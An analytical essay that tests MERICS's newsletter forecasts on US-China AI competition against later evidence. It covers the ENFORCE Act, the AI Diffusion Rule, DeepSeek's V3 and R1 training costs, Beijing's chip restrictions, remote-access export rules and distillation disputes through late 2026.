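The two-sentence entry on Paris in MERICS's digest summarised a Reuters report that Zhang had attended and that China was willing to cooperate on safety and share its achievements in AI. Two weeks later, MERICS's *US-Russia thaw + US-China investments + Beijing woos the private sector* covered Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, including the founder of DeepSeek. MERICS's issue of 11 July 2025 has no item on AI governance, but it came out two weeks before the Shanghai conference, which a later issue may have covered.

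## Chips, open models and DeepSeek

MERICS gave far more space to the competition between American and Chinese AI companies than to AI diplomacy. At least three top stories in *China Essentials* covered the competition, in August 2024, January 2025 and November 2025, and all three quote Rebecca Arcesati. The January story, on DeepSeek, also contains the forecast most worth testing, which is that US export controls would slow China down, but only after a delay.

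### The ENFORCE Act and the lobbyists

MERICS's *US-China AI competition + Deng Xiaoping's 120th birthday + South China Sea* opens with two opinion pieces from July 2024. In one, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a US-led group of democracies to keep control of the most advanced AI and thought this justified some security restrictions. In the other, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, argued for "decentralized and open innovation". He believed Chinese actors would exploit American models anyway, and that openness was America's main advantage.

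Each man's view of China suited his own business, and Arcesati warned that interest groups in the industry would "use the China card" to lobby for the policies they wanted. The prediction proved correct. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) describes a later case, the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to put American customers first that the Senate had attached to its annual defence bill. Microsoft, a major buyer of AI chips, supported the proposal, while Nvidia, which sells them, opposed it.

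The top story was mainly about the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls from chips to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, could already block sales of advanced chips. But according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), it had no clear authority over AI systems, so an American company could sell its best model to China without applying for a licence. The bill would have given BIS this authority, without requiring BIS to use it, and would also have let it restrict Americans' work with Chinese laboratories.

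As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) covered AI systems that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically, evade human control through deception, or make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build. MERICS expected an exemption for open-source models. The introduced text has none, but the expectation was reasonable because US export rules generally don't restrict published software.

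MERICS wrote that Congress was "working through the details", but the last recorded action on the bill had already taken place. The committee approved it by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), and AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* (2024) lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

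In the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule without waiting for the law. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and also covered some unpublished model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence for weights trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that BIS would have presumed against granting it. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the control exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. Each large open release could therefore have loosened the control a little.

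### The claim about Llama

In the same story, MERICS wrote that most Chinese models "were built on Meta's own Llama architecture", and listed no source specifically about this. An architecture is only a model's design. A developer who copies it still has to train the model, while one who starts from Llama's weights also benefits from Meta's training. A reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean that most Chinese models started from Llama's weights, and concluded that Chinese AI depended on Meta.

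The claim was wrong about DeepSeek in both senses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a base model with the company's own variants of two components, both already tested in its previous model, V2. When DeepSeek later made six smaller versions of R1, it built four on models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two on Llama. These cases do not show what "most" Chinese developers were doing in mid-2024, but the claim was a poor guide to the companies that mattered most a few months later.

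### DeepSeek's R1

In late January 2025, MERICS reported that the Nasdaq had fallen 3 percent that Monday and that Nvidia had lost USD 589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on only about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, according to MERICS.

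DeepSeek made R1 in two stages. It first trained the base model, V3, to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). It then trained V3 to reason, mainly on questions whose answers a computer can check. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training.

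| | Base model V3 | Reasoning training for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 512 H800s |
| Computing time | 2.788 million GPU hours | 147,000 GPU hours |
| Cost at USD 2 per GPU hour | USD 5.576 million | USD 294,000 |

The newsletter's chip figure is therefore for V3. MERICS could not have given the correct figure for R1, because DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of the reasoning training in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The error does little to weaken the story's argument, since R1 could not exist without V3 and the reasoning training took only 5 percent of the combined computing time.

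The phrase "at a fraction of the cost" needs qualifying, because DeepSeek's figure for V3 is a notional rental price for the final training run and excludes earlier research and test runs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports other estimates ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

The reported computing time is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the size of the model and its training data that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million GPU hours, which is close to the reported number. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips to train a version of Llama that performed about as well as V3 or worse. DeepSeek was clearly efficient, but a competitor starting from nothing could not have repeated its work for under USD 6 million.

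R1 mattered less commercially than the stock market's reaction suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one" used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, since R1 was downloaded 10.9 million times on one platform, but they see a real contrast with the Chinese open models of mid-2026, which can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

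### Why the controls were supposed to bite later

Many commentators took R1 as proof that the export controls had failed. MERICS disagreed, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Export controls take a while to have an effect.
2. Chinese companies could stockpile Nvidia chips until the US tightened the controls in October 2023.
3. DeepSeek therefore built R1 before the restrictions could show their full impact, and its success is "not a lesson on the failure of export controls".
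4. Meanwhile, scarcity may be forcing a traditionally wasteful innovation system to become more efficient.
5. State money could undermine this, because it usually comes with a say in strategic decisions. China had just set up an AI fund with initial capital of CNY 60 billion (USD 8.2 billion).

The evidence on the chips mostly supports the first three steps. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before the restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder. But Nvidia had developed the H800 for the Chinese market to stay within the limits that Washington set in 2022. DeepSeek therefore benefited from a loophole as well as a delay, though Arcesati mentions only the delay in the quotation. To close a loophole, a government has to rewrite its rules rather than just wait for them to work.

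The argument about scarcity is plausible but hard to prove. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token, and DeepSeek worked hard to keep its chips busy while they exchanged data. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's researchers credit designing software and hardware together in this way for their results with "just" 2,048 chips. But companies try to save money even when chips aren't scarce, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited hardware.

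Efficiency also didn't remove the need for chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3 follows the known relationship between computing power and training, so an efficient laboratory still gains from more computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to agree. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which, if he is right, a state fund would not have solved.

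DeepSeek was privately backed, so its case offers little evidence about the drawbacks of state money. MERICS also compared the Chinese fund with a USD 500 billion private investment plan that Donald Trump had announced. The two figures are not really comparable, because the Chinese figure is a fund's starting capital and the US figure is an announced total for infrastructure.

Like the forecast about Ernie Bot, the forecast that the controls will bite later lacks a date and a measure. "Later" could mean one year or five, and "bite" could mean a wider gap in capabilities, higher costs or a limit on how many customers a Chinese company can serve.

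### The bet on Chinese chips

MERICS's top story on 13 November 2025 was a report that Beijing was itself restricting foreign AI chips by ordering state-funded data centres to get rid of them. Sites less than 30 percent complete would have to remove chips they had already installed. MERICS noted that official Chinese sources had not confirmed the order.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that US restrictions would cut his company's share of the Chinese market for such chips from 95 percent to zero. MERICS thought this was probably exaggerated. It put Nvidia's share at roughly 54 percent and noted that the Trump administration had approved sales of the H20, a less powerful chip. It also noted that Huang was lobbying for permission to sell more in China, which illustrates Arcesati's point about the China card.

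According to the story, Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than an H20 for the same output, and the government had promised data centres that used them a discount of up to 50 percent on power. At the full discount, electricity for a Chinese chip would cost 25 to 35 percent less than full-price electricity for an H20 doing the same work, so the state could pay for the extra power. The harder problems were how well chips from Huawei and Moore Threads performed and how many these companies could produce. MERICS mentioned both only briefly.

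Arcesati judged that the policy "does not mean that China can do without NVIDIA", and that China accepts inefficiency and enormous losses for strategic goals. The headline calls this a "costly bet", but the story gives neither the total investment nor an estimate of the returns, so readers could not judge the cost. This account also seems at odds with the January story, in which scarcity was making Chinese innovation less wasteful. They can both be true, since a laboratory may economise on chips while the state overspends on making them, but MERICS did not discuss this.

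### What became of the controls

The forecast assumed that Washington would keep tightening its controls, and MERICS added the condition "assuming that they are enforced". But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026.

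Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. The US addressed this on 19 November 2026, almost two years after the DeepSeek story. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

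The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. By Nvidia's specifications, that is roughly 760 H800s, just over a third of the number DeepSeek used for V3. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### The gap in late 2026

If the controls were having a clear effect by the end of 2026, Chinese models should have fallen further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

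*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a similar result on a combined index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

R1 had come out about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, so the gap in late 2026 was no larger than in January 2025. It may have been larger in between. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot's previous model, K3, had cut the lag from more than a year to about four months. The controls may therefore have widened the gap for a time before it narrowed again, but the evidence is weak because the comparisons use different methods.

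### Distillation and the case against the controls

Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is a normal technique, and DeepSeek used it to make the six smaller versions of R1, with about 800,000 training examples. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. MERICS mentioned in January 2025 that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's work, but did not consider what it would mean for the export controls.

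The US government has since joined the dispute. In the two months before K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI took action against distillation, according to She Zongming. Anthropic renewed its complaints, and OpenAI published its first report on its own countermeasures. Some observers concluded that the breakthroughs in Chinese open models came from distillation.

Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own technical innovations. She Zongming adds that the company improved on K3 even after American laboratories strengthened their defences, and considers this a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. This is a fair point against the extreme version of the claim, but Moonshot could have collected data before the defences improved, and a company can invent a new architecture and still train it on the outputs of another company's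 model.

If distillation did play a large part, Chinese companies were benefiting indirectly from the computing power that American labs had used to build their models. Chip controls can't prevent that, however strictly the US enforces them.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing models near the frontier. The results of late 2026 make this hard to dispute, and anyone who expected the controls to keep China far behind was wrong. Whether the controls slowed China down depends on what Chinese laboratories would have built with all the chips they wanted.

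Critics also argue that the controls pushed China towards self-reliance. The November 2025 story partly supports them, because Beijing was discouraging purchases even of chips that Washington allowed. Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, but the controls gave them a good reason to hurry and Chinese chipmakers a protected market. At the time, domestic chips were still less efficient, and companies struggled to make enough of them.

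MERICS's forecast has not come true so far, at least as measured by the gap between the best models, but the US has not properly tested it either. The rule on remote access may be a better test.
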